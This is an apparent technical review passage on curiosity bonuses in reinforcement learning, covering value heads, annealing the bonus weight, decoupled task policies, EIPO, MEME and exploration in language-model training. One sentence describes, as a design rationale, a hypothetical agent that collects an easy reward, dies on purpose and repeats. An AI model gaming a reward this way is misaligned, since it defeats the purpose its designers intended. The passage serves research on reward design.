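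The extrinsic head predicts reward only up to the end of the current game, while the intrinsic head's prediction continues into the next game. Burda and colleagues argue that if dying cut off all future intrinsic reward, the agent would avoid risky jumps, even ones that might lead to an unseen room. If the extrinsic prediction also continued into the next game, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

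### Why deleting a head changes nothing

During training, each head produces an error at every step:

$$\delta^E_t = r^e_t + \gamma_E V_E(s_{t+1}) - V_E(s_t), \qquad \delta^I_t = r^i_t + \gamma_I V_I(s_{t+1}) - V_I(s_t)$$

A positive error means that the step went better than the head expected. A discounted sum of such errors over the following steps gives an advantage for each reward, and the agent adds the two:

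$$A_t = A^E_t + \beta A^I_t$$

Burda and colleagues multiply the extrinsic reward by 2 and the intrinsic reward by 1, which amounts to β = 0.5. The actor $\pi_\theta$ then learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 0.9, 1.1)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the updated actor divided by its probability before the update. A positive advantage pushes the ratio up until the action is 10% more likely than before, where the clip removes any further gain, and a negative advantage pushes it down in the same way.

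The heads affect the actor only through $A_t$. At test time there are no updates, so the agent needs no advantage, and all it does is draw an action:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The actor computes action probabilities without using the value heads, β or the bonus, so deleting either the intrinsic or the extrinsic head leaves those probabilities unchanged. If the heads share layers with the actor, the intrinsic reward has shaped those layers too, but they remain after the intrinsic head is deleted.

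Suppose jumping over a skull has an extrinsic advantage of −0.1, because the agent might die, and an intrinsic advantage of 0.4. With β = 0.5, the combined advantage is −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, so the update makes the jump more likely. If many such updates raise its probability to 80%, deleting the intrinsic head afterward leaves it at 80%. With β = 0 during training, the advantage would have been −0.1, and the update would have made the jump less likely.

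A user also cannot get a task policy from the extrinsic head, as they could in an agent that chooses actions with its critic. The extrinsic head estimates how good a state is but does not rank the actions available there. To choose an action with it, the agent would need some way to try each action and see the resulting state.

### One head or two

When both rewards have the same discount factor and the same rule for the end of a game, the second head is redundant even during training. As with Agent57's two critics, the two heads' errors add up to the error of a single critic trained on the mixed reward, so with exact values the actor would receive the same advantages from one head as from two.

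Burda and colleagues still expected two value heads to help, because the critic gets an additional training signal and because the bonus keeps changing while the game's scoring rule does not. In their test on Montezuma's Revenge, a single head did slightly better, and its advantage was larger for actors with recurrent memory.

Two value heads are necessary when the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards have different discount factors, or when only one of the returns continues after a game ends. Letting the intrinsic return continue across games increased the number of rooms explored, though the average score stayed about the same. Raising the extrinsic discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but raising the intrinsic one as well made it worse. Splitting the values did help Agent57 in Surround, but Agent57 learns them in separate networks and also uses them to choose actions.

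### Dancing with skulls

Once the trained agent had collected all the points it reliably could, it often began interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behavior in Pitfall!. They suggest that dangerous states still earn a bonus because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

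The design of the critic probably contributes. When no more points are within reach, dying barely lowers the agent's extrinsic value. It also does little to lower the intrinsic value, because the intrinsic return continues in the next game.

This exploration serves no task, but the agent was still receiving the bonus in training, so it isn't a leftover exploration habit. Testing the same actor without computing the bonus would only produce the same dance. Continuing to train it on the score alone would show how long the dance lasts, but Burda and colleagues don't report that experiment.

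Burda and colleagues report a case in which an actor lost a behavior as its reward faded. They trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with the bonus alone and no reward for points. The agents still scored, because picking up a key opens the way to new rooms, and in the best setting four of five runs reached 6,700 points at their peak. The scores later fell, and Burda and colleagues explain that the agent had no incentive to repeat these interactions once they had become familiar. Other novelty was still drawing the agent away, however, so this case differs from one in which the bonus disappears altogether.

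### Letting the bonus fade during training

Designers usually rely on the bonus becoming small before training ends, rather than switching it off at test time. Some bonuses shrink by themselves. Caron and colleagues prove this for bonuses based on information gain, which measures how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about its environment. Otherwise the designer can anneal β (lower it on a schedule). Either way, the combined advantage becomes the extrinsic advantage while the actor is still learning. In the skull example it falls from 0.1 to −0.1, and each further update makes the jump less likely.

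Annealing may still leave some exploration. Where nothing the agent does affects the score, the extrinsic advantage is about zero for every action, so the updates do little to change the actor's preferences. The agent of Burda and colleagues has a term that rewards randomness, but its weight is only 0.001. PPO also learns only from games played by the current actor, so it directly corrects only behavior that still occurs. Annealing would probably first remove exploration that lowers the score, and might never remove exploration that doesn't affect it.

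Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, compared annealing schedules on a language model. The model writes several answers to a math problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The language model is the actor, its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of one). The training method in this comparison, GRPO, has no critic. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average for the group of answers, divided by the group's standard deviation. The bonus is larger for answers to which the model assigned a low probability.

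| Schedule for the bonus | Average accuracy on four math benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Linear decay | 48.7% |
| Cosine decay | 49.7% |
| Held high, then removed abruptly | 50.6% |

The constant and abrupt schedules train identically until the abrupt schedule removes the bonus. The policy's entropy (the randomness of its choices) kept fluctuating with a constant bonus but was more stable with abrupt removal. The updates after the removal must have produced this difference, since a test at the moment of removal would have compared two identical models.

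In a second version, Dai and colleagues used PPO with a critic that had up to 16 value heads, and the bonus was the disagreement between the heads. The heads still influence the model only through the advantage, so they play no part in choosing actions at test time, just as in the 2018 agent.

Most current methods that combine intrinsic and task rewards for language models use fixed settings rather than annealing, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Some researchers try to keep the bonus from fading. In *What You Think Is What You See*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) train a vision-language agent, which takes in images and writes out its reasoning and actions. Its bonus is the mismatch between the next state it predicts in words and the image it then sees. A small network that links words to images learns so fast that the bonus vanishes early, so they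 reset this network whenever its error levels off. Success rates rose after the resets.

*Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) adds a random-network bonus to the training of a robot policy. It measures novelty against the recent average so that the bonus does not shrink to nothing. The critic has a single head for the mixed reward. In early tests with one training run per setting, the bonus did not improve performance on 65 tasks that the robot could not do at the start. The robot succeeded in 3 of 1,156 attempts with the bonus and 5 of 1,106 without it.

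### What remains in language models and agents

In all of these systems, the bonus is part of the training signal and is absent at test time. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) instead describes a bonus that is applied at test time and can be switched off there. As the model writes, the method multiplies the probability of each candidate token by exp(βr), where r is the token's novelty. Setting β = 0 makes this factor 1 for every token, which restores the original model's probabilities, because the bonus acts directly on the output without changing the model's parameters.

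*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent curious only if its predictions keep improving as it acts. By this definition, a language model is no longer curious once it is in use, because its parameters are fixed. A model trained with a bonus can still behave differently from one trained without it.

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, provide the most useful measurements of such a difference. They trained language models on math problems with and without a random-network bonus for unusual correct solutions, at β = 0.5. They also tried a third arrangement, in which one model, the explorer, receives the bonus and a separate student learns from a selection of the explorer's correct solutions. The student then trains on correctness alone. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, they found:

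| Training | Distinct 4-grams | Distinct answers per problem | Solved in one try | Solved in 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.308 | 8.50 | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| Correctness plus bonus | 0.342 | 9.39 | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| Student of a curious explorer | 0.357 | 9.93 | 48.9% | 77.8% |

The first column gives the share of 4-grams (runs of four words) that are distinct across a model's answers to the same problem. The two diversity columns cover one competition's 30 problems, and the other two are averages over five benchmarks.

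The second row comes close to a leftover exploration habit in the strict sense. The bonus is the intended difference from the first row, it isn't used during the test, and the extra variety doesn't help the model solve more problems, even with 64 tries. A 4-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern. But the differences are small, and varied wording is a weak measure of exploration. The bonus also stayed on until the end of training, so the result doesn't show whether annealing it would have removed the variety.

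The student's variety is useful, since the student solves more problems both in one try and in 64. This variety also persisted through 100 updates without any bonus, although these used a lower learning rate than the other runs. More variety in the explorer did not always carry over to the student. At β = 2, the explorer's share of distinct 4-grams rose to 0.550, but its student's fell to 0.283, below that of the model trained only on correctness.

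Punjwani and Goldblum also found that training directly with the bonus did lasting harm. The model scored lower than it had before training on tests of general abilities such as knowledge and instruction following. They point out that a reward for correct math covers only a small part of what a language model can do, so it can't be used to detect or repair such damage. Annealing has the same weakness, because training at β = 0 corrects only what the task reward measures.

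Whether variety lasts also depends on what the bonus rewards. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compares two kinds of bonus. The first rewards final answers that have been rare throughout training, and shrinks as their counts grow. It can improve accuracy in a single try but does not guarantee varied output from the trained model. The second penalizes repeated answers within the current batch, at every stage of training, and gives a better balance of accuracy and variety at test time. The two differ in much the same way as the 2018 agent's fading bonus and the episodic reward in Never Give Up.

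For agents that act over many steps, test-time measurements are rarer, and Li and colleagues report only success rates and similar task scores. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares an agent trained with a small intrinsic penalty, which broadened its exploration during training, with one trained without it. On the same test episodes, the agent trained with the penalty made about half as many further invalid moves after its initial one (4.65 per episode against 9.87 in one set of tests). It also followed an invalid move with a valid one more often (60% of the time against 47%). The lasting effect looks more like skill at using feedback than a tendency to explore.

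An agent can keep exploring without a bonus when exploration is all it has learned to do. In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate exploration of 86 web applications, cutting each recorded run after the last step that executed new code. In ten unfamiliar applications, the model triggered new code in an average of 20.7 of 50 steps, compared with 8.4 and 5.9 for two other open agents. The novelty measure was used only to score these runs and was not an input to the agent. The agents differ in their underlying models and memory, so the training on novelty may not account for the whole gap.

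## Decoupled RL and EIPO: a separate policy for the task reward

An actor trained on the sum of the task reward and a curiosity bonus has no setting that removes curiosity from its behavior. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a weighted sum as a common way to combine the two rewards, but several designs instead train a separate task policy that never receives the bonus. Switching curiosity off then means running only the task policy.

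### Learning from a curious policy's games

*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) trains two policies at once. A curious policy μ plays all the training games and learns from $r^e + \beta r^i$. A task policy π learns from the same games using only the extrinsic reward $r^e$. It has its own network and plays only at test time. By default, Never Give Up's zero-weight policy instead learns from its own games and shares its network with the curious policies.

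The separate task policy was meant to improve stability. A fading bonus changes the curious policy's objective during training, and the results depend heavily on β and on how fast the bonus fades. The task policy's objective includes neither β nor the fading schedule.

Its data, however, come from a policy that acts differently. Actor-critic methods normally assume that an actor learns from its own actions, so Schäfer and colleagues multiply each update to the actor and its critic by an importance weight:

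$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}, \qquad \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,\rho\, f(s,a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, f(s,a)$$

The second equation shows why the weight works. For any quantity f, averaging f over the curious policy's actions with the weight gives the same result as averaging it over the task policy's actions without the weight. If the curious policy chooses "stay" on some square 5% of the time and the task policy would choose it 50% of the time, each "stay" in the data counts ten times.

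The weight corrects for how often the curious policy takes an action in a state, but not for how often it visits the state. It also can't supply missing experience. If a reward requires staying on that square for ten steps in a row, the curious policy earns it about once in ten trillion attempts, and giving the few recorded stays ten times the weight doesn't add an example of earning it.

Schäfer and colleagues' DeA2C trains the task policy with A2C, an actor-critic method. Another version, DeDQN, uses Q-learning, which needs no importance weights because its target uses the best next action, regardless of which action the exploration policy took.

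### DeepSea and Hallway

The experiments use two small tasks. DeepSea is a square grid in which the agent moves down one row per step, going either left or right. Only an agent that goes right on every step reaches the goal and its reward of 1. Each move right carries a small penalty, 0.01 in total, so the immediate rewards discourage the only route to the goal. With 14 rows, an agent moving at random reaches the goal about once in 16,000 episodes. The same behaviour serves both exploration and the task reward here, because the goal is also the hardest place to reach.

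They conflict in Hallway, where the agent starts at the left end of a corridor and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, then another 1 each time it stays there for ten steps. Moving right or staying still gives a reward of -0.01, and moving left gives 0. Some versions have more empty squares beyond the goal, which attract a curious agent when it should stay at the goal. In "Hallway 30-0" the goal is 30 squares away with nothing beyond it, and "Hallway 30-30" adds 30 squares past the goal.

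The table gives results with a count-based bonus, which equals one over the square root of the number of visits to a state. Each entry averages five runs and 100 tests spread throughout training. The "best possible" column for Hallway follows from the rules of the task.

| Task | Best possible | Never curious (A2C) | Curious (A2C with bonus) | Task policy (DeA2C) | Task policy (DeDQN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
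| DeepSea 10 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DeepSea 14 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| DeepSea 20 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Hallway 20-20 | 2.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| Hallway 30-0 | 3.40 | 0.28 | −0.33 | 0.55 | −0.17 |
| Hallway 30-30 | 3.40 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.22 | −0.10 |

Separating the policies helps most in Hallway 30-0, where the curious agent averages −0.33 and DeA2C averages 0.55. In DeepSea 14, it lowers the average from 0.94 to 0.65. In Hallway 30-30, the task policy outperforms the curious agent but not the agent trained without intrinsic reward.

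These averages depend on both how well an agent eventually plays and how quickly and steadily it learns. In their best single test, the curious agent and DeA2C both score 0.99 in DeepSea 14, while in Hallway 30-0 the curious agent scores 0.52 and DeA2C scores 0.55. So most of the gain and most of the loss come from differences in the speed and steadiness of learning.

A return of 0.55 isn't good play either. An agent that reaches the goal after 30 steps has 0.70. If it then moves back and forth between the goal and the square to its left, it loses 0.01 on every other step and finishes with exactly 0.55. Schäfer and colleagues confirm that most of the baselines and some of the decoupled agents end up doing this, presumably because an agent that stays at the goal is penalized at every step and rewarded only after ten.

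The agent without any bonus seems to pace too. Its best result in Hallway 10-0 is an average of 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.34, which is what four runs of pacing (0.85 each) and one run scoring zero would give. The task's own penalties are therefore enough to explain the pacing, without any leftover exploration.

The type of bonus can matter more than having a second policy. In Hallway 30-0, a single curious agent with a bonus based on prediction error averages 1.16, the best of any method, while DeA2C with the same bonus averages 0.52.

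### Distribution shift and the pull back together

DeDQN does well in DeepSea but scores below zero in every Hallway task with the count-based bonus. Q-learning works reliably on another policy's data only if those data cover every action well enough. An ordinary Q-learning agent that overestimates an action will soon try it and correct the estimate. DeDQN's task policy can't test its estimates this way, because only the curious policy acts during training.

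Schäfer and colleagues suspect that this kind of mismatch, called distribution shift, caused the unsteady results of all their decoupled agents. As the two policies diverge, the data contain fewer of the actions the task policy would take. In DeepSea 14, the importance weights became unstable, and some of their swings coincided with drops in DeA2C's score. Clipping the weights gave similar results.

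They then trained the data-gathering policy on the bonus alone to increase the mismatch. The policies diverged further, and the task policy appeared to perform worse in Hallway 20-20. In DeepSea 10, however, it learned to solve the task even though the data-gathering policy never reached high scores. A task policy can therefore learn to play well from games in which good play is rare.

To limit the shift, the researchers added a penalty on the difference between the policies, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

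$$D_{KL}(\pi, \mu) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}$$

The penalty is zero when the policies are identical and grows as they diverge. It can apply to the curious policy, the task policy or both. In the first two tasks tested, it kept the policies close and made returns steadier, but results in wider tests were mixed. In Hallway 10-10 with β = 4, the penalty raised DeA2C's average from 0.67 to 0.83. In DeepSea 10 with β = 10, it lowered DeA2C's average from 0.93 to 0.74.

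Which policy the penalty pulls matters a great deal for whether exploration persists. Pulling the curious policy toward the task policy only changes the data, whereas the reverse gives the task policy a reason to explore that is unrelated to the score. Where several actions are equally good for the task, even a tiny penalty would make the task policy copy the curious policy's preferences. In Hallway, the pull on the task policy was a hundred times weaker than the pull on the curious one, but in DeepSea the two were equal.

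### EIPO: a curious policy that may not lose points

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, also train two policies but tie them together through their scores. Their method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), looks for the policy with the highest mixed return among those that earn as much task reward as possible. Write μ for the mixed policy, π for the task policy, $J_E$ for expected task return and $J_{E+I}$ for the expected sum of both rewards:

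$$\max_\mu J_{E+I}(\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\mu) = \max_\pi J_E(\pi)$$

In Hallway, such a policy would have to stay on the goal square whenever leaving it would lose points, and could explore only where exploring lost no points.

Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so EIPO uses its current task policy as the standard. It replaces the constraint with a penalty whose strength, α, changes during training:

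$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0} \max_\mu \left[ J_{E+I}(\mu) + \alpha \left( J_E(\mu) - \max_\pi J_E(\pi) \right) \right]$$

When the mixed policy earns less than the task policy, α rises. The mixed policy in effect maximizes $(1+\alpha)r^e + r^i$, which has the same best policy as $r^e + \beta r^i$ with β = 1/(1+α). EIPO starts at α = 0.5, or β ≈ 0.67. Raising α to 9 would lower β to 0.1, but no finite α makes β zero.

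EIPO alternates between two training stages. In the first, the mixed policy plays and the task policy learns from its games, and in the second they swap roles. EIPO switches when the current stage stops improving its objective, because Chen and colleagues found that switching at every iteration hindered performance. Unlike in Decoupled RL, the task policy therefore gathers part of the data, so the actions it selects are tried during training.

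The two policies share image-processing layers to save memory, which risks the interference that probably hurt Never Give Up. To counter it, each stage has an auxiliary objective, so that updates to the shared layers must serve both policies. While one policy learns from the other's games, the policy that played those games also trains on its own reward. This is the score alone for the task policy and the mixed reward for the mixed policy.

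### How curiosity can still reach the task policy

The auxiliary objective matters for another reason, which the equations reveal. When the task policy learns from the mixed policy's games, the quantity that scores each action is

$$U = \alpha\, r^e + \gamma V_{E+I}(s') - V_{E+I}(s)$$

where $V_{E+I}$ is the mixed policy's value for both rewards together. Novelty at the current step does not count, but novelty that the mixed policy expects later does. Over whole games played by the task policy the value terms cancel, so in exact form the objective depends only on the score. But the practical update uses states that the mixed policy visited and adjusts the choice in each state separately, so they need not cancel there.

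In the earlier two-decision example, the agent chooses Left for 4 points or Right to reach M, where it chooses Collect for 10 points or Wander for 20 units of novelty. The mixed policy wanders, so M has a mixed value of 20. With α = 0.5, no discounting, and the last term dropped because it is the same for both actions, Left scores 0.5 × 4 = 2 and Right scores 20. In M, Collect scores 5 and Wander 0. The task policy therefore goes Right and collects, which is the best plan and better than the result of zeroing β in the curious critic.

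But if Wander led to a second room that held the novelty, Wander would score 20 and Collect 5, and this update would push the task policy to give up the points. The other stage, in which the task policy plays and trains on the score alone, would have to correct this. So although EIPO's task policy has no curiosity bonus in its own objective, some of its updates can still favor exploration.

### Results on 61 Atari games

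Chen and colleagues used the random network distillation bonus and trained each agent for about 49 million frames per game (twice that for Montezuma's Revenge), far fewer than for Never Give Up. They compared methods by the probability that a run of one beats a run of another on the same game, averaged over all 61 games. The ordinary curious agent beat an agent without a bonus with probability 0.49, so the bonus helped about as often as it hurt. EIPO beat the agent without a bonus with probability 0.65, and an agent whose bonus decayed on a fixed schedule with probability 0.59.

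James Bond and Montezuma's Revenge are the paper's showcase, because the bonus ruins the score in one and is essential in the other:

| Game | No bonus | Bonus | Bonus, normalized score | Decoupled | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 14,996 | 15,352 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,485 |
| Robotank | 37.4 | 24.9 | 38.5 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 9,965 | 4,929 |

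EIPO does well in both games, but so does the agent in the third column of scores. That agent has a single mixed policy and differs from the ordinary curious agent only in rescaling the game's rewards by how much they vary. EIPO uses the same rescaling, so most of the improvement in these two games comes from putting the two rewards on comparable scales, not from a second policy. The evidence for the constraint comes from the wider comparison, in which EIPO also beats the rescaled agent more often than not.

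Robotank is one of the games where Never Give Up's zero-weight policy fails worst. EIPO shows no deficit there, though rescaling alone does nearly as well. In Gopher, EIPO scores far below the ordinary curious agent and slightly below the agent without a bonus.

The "decoupled" column is an adaptation of Decoupled RL by Chen and colleagues, with a KL penalty that holds the mixed policy close to the task policy. It matches EIPO in Robotank and collapses in Montezuma's Revenge. The penalty may be the reason. Until someone finds a reward, the task policy has nothing to learn from, and a curious policy that must resemble it will struggle to travel far enough to find one. Across the 30 games where the bonus helps, the adaptation's median score equals that of the agent without a bonus, while EIPO's is 1.13 times as high. (EIPO's much larger lead in mean score comes almost entirely from Montezuma's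 Revenge, where dividing by 0.2 gives an enormous ratio.)

EIPO adjusted less well to another bonus, based on the error in predicting the next state. It played the racing game Enduro poorly with this bonus, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its "inability to completely turn off the effects of intrinsic rewards". With random network distillation, EIPO scored 1,093 in the same game, slightly more than the 1,025 scored by the agent without a bonus. The failure therefore depends on the bonus as well as the method. It could come from an α that stayed too low, from the shared layers or from the mixed values in U, but we can't tell which from the scores.

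### Calling an explorer, and later designs

Deep Explore Options lets the task policy choose when to explore. *Deep Learning of Intrinsically Motivated Options in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Bagot, Mets and colleagues, 2022) trains this policy, the "Exploiter", on the game score alone and one or more "Explorers" on intrinsic rewards alone. For each Explorer, the Exploiter has an extra action that gives that Explorer control for 50 steps. All of them learn from the same pool of data and share their visual layers.

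Every million frames, Bagot and colleagues tested the Exploiter by itself, without the extra actions, on 11 Atari games. In every game except Solaris, it scored better alone than with forced visits from the Explorers. The clearest case is Pitfall!, where the Explorers were drawn to interactions that lose points, while the Exploiter learned to stand still for a score of zero. Sharing layers and data with the Explorers did not make it imitate them. Standing still takes little skill, though, and the agent never found the treasures that Never Give Up reached.

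Even so, sharing layers affected what the Exploiter learned. In a small grid world whose input included a map of visited squares, an Exploiter trained alone essentially ignored the map. When it shared layers with an Explorer, its internal features carried information about where it had been, which Bagot and colleagues found helped it score. A leftover exploration habit would also need this information, so a test of such agents should check what the task policy does with it.

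*Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives each agent in a team an exploration policy for use only during training. The agent follows this policy with a fixed probability and its task policy the rest of the time. The task policy learns only from the team's reward, on data that include its own choices, which should reduce distribution shift.

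A newer method shows that having separate policies does not guarantee that one of them is unaffected by intrinsic reward. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, start several exploratory policies as copies of a base policy and give each five updates on its own intrinsic reward. They then measure how much task reward the updated policies earn and adjust the base policy so that the next round of intrinsic-reward updates produces policies that earn more. The final policy is the best exploratory one, which is five intrinsic-reward updates away from the base policy.

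The illustration has two parameters, with the best task performance at (0, 0) and the best intrinsic performance at (0, −2). The base policy compensates for the curious updates by settling at the point from which five of them lead to (0, 0), which is about (0, 4.1) with a step size of 0.1. Running the base policy at test time without the curious updates would therefore worsen task performance, even though the base policy's own updates aim only at the task reward.

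*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) explores by tree search guided by uncertainty, without training a curious policy, so there is no such policy whose habits could carry over to test time. Its rationale is that training a policy to maximize an exploration bonus may be fundamentally inefficient in hard games.

### Curiosity still chooses the data

A separate task policy removes the curious objective, but β continues to matter through the games it learns from. Schäfer and colleagues varied β over four orders of magnitude in Hallway 10-10, with these average scores:

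| Intrinsic weight β | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious agent (A2C with bonus) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.32 | −0.09 |
| Task policy (DeA2C) | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

At β = 100 the curious agent is useless at the task, yet a task policy trained on such an agent's games does almost as well as one trained at β = 1. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a bad curious objective need not spoil the task policy. At β = 0.01 the task policy does much worse than the curious agent, which learns from its own play. The task policy's reward is the same in every column, so only its training data differs.

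The data can also determine whether a task policy finds the best behavior. In the same task, DeDQN's best test result rises from 0.43 at β = 1 to 1.60 at β = 10, close to the maximum of 1.80. Its average stays near zero, however.

These effects of curiosity persist when the intrinsic reward has zero weight, but they are not exploration habits. The curious policy's preferences cannot directly influence the task policy if the two use separate networks and no KL penalty pulls the task policy toward the curious one. Shared layers or a KL penalty can allow that influence, and both are common because they save memory or stabilize learning.

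## MEME and mode-switching agents: two heads on a shared network

Agent57 estimates intrinsic and extrinsic values with separate networks, which take a lot of compute to run and can't share learned features. MEME, its 2022 successor by Kapturowski and colleagues, puts both values back on a shared network. MEME beat the human reference player in all 57 Atari games within 390 million frames (about 75 days of play at 60 frames per second), while Agent57 needed 78 billion (about 41 years).

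If sharing a network always let curiosity damage the task policy, Never Give Up's failures should have returned. In the games with small rewards, where they were worst, they mostly did not:

| Game | Never Give Up | Agent57, 1 billion frames | Agent57, 90 billion frames | MEME, 1 billion frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surround | −9.3 | −8.6 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| Double Dunk | −12.6 | −21.8 | 23.6 | 23.7 |
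| Tennis | 11.1 | −18.3 | 23.4 | 22.8 |
| Robotank | 11.6 | 13.7 | 116.9 | 114.5 |
| Ice Hockey | −3.2 | −14.9 | 62.3 | 47.2 |

Agent57 has separate networks, but it was still losing nearly every round of Surround after a billion frames. MEME's lower score in Ice Hockey may only reflect its shorter training, since the score was 26.1 at 200 million frames and still rising afterward.

### What the policies share

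MEME has 16 policies instead of 32. The intrinsic reward weight is 0 for policy 0, about 0.0001 for policy 1 and 0.1 for policy 15. An image-processing torso feeds a recurrent core, which feeds one value head for each reward.

MEME gives each head 16 sets of outputs, one per policy, instead of feeding the policy index to the recurrent core as Never Give Up does. All the policies therefore use the same visual features and the same memory of the episode, and differ only in the last layer of each head. The zero-weight policy shares even more of the network with the policies trained with intrinsic reward than it did in Never Give Up.

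MEME also trains the two heads differently from Agent57. Agent57 fits each value to its own return, but MEME fits only their sum, by minimizing

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q_e + \beta_j Q_i - G\big)^2$$

where G is the estimated return for the mixed reward. Kapturowski and colleagues chose this because the agent acts on the sum, and because the two ways of training give different updates when the heads share parameters. The cost, they write, is that the split "no longer carries a strict semantic meaning".

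Suppose an action has a mixed return of 3 at β = 0.1. The extrinsic and intrinsic heads could output 2 and 10, 3 and 0, or 1 and 20, and the error would be zero. The extrinsic head's output at a curious index therefore need not be the expected score of any policy. A user who ignored the intrinsic head there would lose even the guarantee that one greedy step cannot lower the expected score.

At index 0, however, the intrinsic term is zero and the extrinsic head trains on the game score alone. The intrinsic outputs for index 0 then get no training, so unlike Agent57's, they can't predict how much novelty the zero-weight policy will encounter.

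### Keeping the shared network stable

Kapturowski and colleagues expected the 16 value functions to differ greatly in size, so that errors in the large ones would dominate learning. They were particularly concerned about games with very small rewards. MEME therefore divides each policy's errors by their standard deviation:

$$\sigma_j = \max(\sigma_j^{\text{running}},\ \sigma_j^{\text{batch}},\ 0.01)$$

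The first term is a running estimate, the second comes from the current batch, and the floor of 0.01 keeps the division from amplifying noise. If errors are typically about 2 at index 15 and 0.05 at index 0, the division scales both to about 1.

A second safeguard, the trust region, compares the current network with a slightly older copy. If an estimate has already moved far from the older one and an update would push it further away, MEME skips the update. This lets the agent bootstrap from its newest estimates, so a rare reward affects other estimates sooner. The torso is deeper than Agent57's. It omits the normalization layers that deep image networks usually have because several common kinds lowered performance in early tests.

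Every policy in MEME learns from every game. Half of the training weight goes to the policy that played the game, and all 16 policies share the other half equally. A game played by the policy at index 15 therefore trains the policy at index 0 with 1/32 of the total weight. This lets the index 0 policy, which gives intrinsic reward no weight, learn directly from rewards that the exploratory policies find. By default, it could not do this in Never Give Up.

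Kapturowski and colleagues removed these components one at a time on eight games. Performance fell most without the trust region and the faster bootstrapping, which they removed together. Normalizing the errors helped less than the other changes, perhaps because it overlaps with the trust region.

### Which part of MEME chooses the action

When an agent chooses actions directly from its action values, the action with the highest estimated value can change from one update to the next. To smooth this out, MEME has a third head, the policy head, which learns to imitate the choices that the action values imply, a process called policy distillation. The agent then uses the policy head to choose its actions.

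MEME learns action values but chooses actions with a separate policy head. Setting β to zero in the sum after training would therefore not affect its behavior, just as deleting a value head doesn't affect the behavior of the Random Network Distillation agent. But MEME's policy head has a separate set of outputs for each index, and those for index 0 are trained to imitate values learned from the game score alone, so selecting index 0 would give a task policy.

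As with Agent57, the published scores may not come from the β = 0 policy, because a bandit picks one of 16 indices for each test episode and only index 0 has β = 0. Kapturowski and colleagues don't report separate scores for that index. The 9.8 in Surround shows that some policy in the family plays the game almost perfectly, but it may not be the β = 0 policy.

As in Never Give Up, an agent tested at index 0 would still receive the previous step's intrinsic reward as an input. Here it would also receive the episodic and long-term parts of that reward.

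### One head instead of two

In an appendix, Kapturowski and colleagues tested whether MEME needs two value heads. They replaced the two heads with one that estimates $Q_e + \beta Q_i$ directly, still with one set of outputs per policy. They trained this version for a billion frames on the eight games used for the other ablations: Frostbite, H.E.R.O., Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Skiing, Solaris, Surround and Tennis.

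Kapturowski and colleagues present the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores. They describe the results as similar to those of the two-headed agent and conclude that separate heads are "no longer important". The published version of the paper reports six runs per game for all experiments, but the caption of its main ablation chart still lists three.

The single head in this experiment removes only the last stage of separation, because the two-headed agent already trained on the sum and shared its torso and recurrent core. At index 0, the training target is the game score in both versions. None of the reported ablations appears to give MEME two fully separate networks, so they don't directly test whether it would still benefit from them.

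### Why separate networks helped Agent57

MEME's success with a single head suggests that one network can represent both exploring and scoring, even though they require very different behavior. If it couldn't, the single-headed MEME should have done poorly in Surround. Separate networks probably helped Agent57 because a single network has trouble learning values of such different sizes.

But MEME's curious policies also get less return from steady wandering, which makes a shared network's task much easier and could have reduced the conflict by itself. Collecting Never Give Up's minimum bonus forever is worth about 9.5 at index 31. It would be worth only about 1.1 at MEME's most curious index, where β is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.97.

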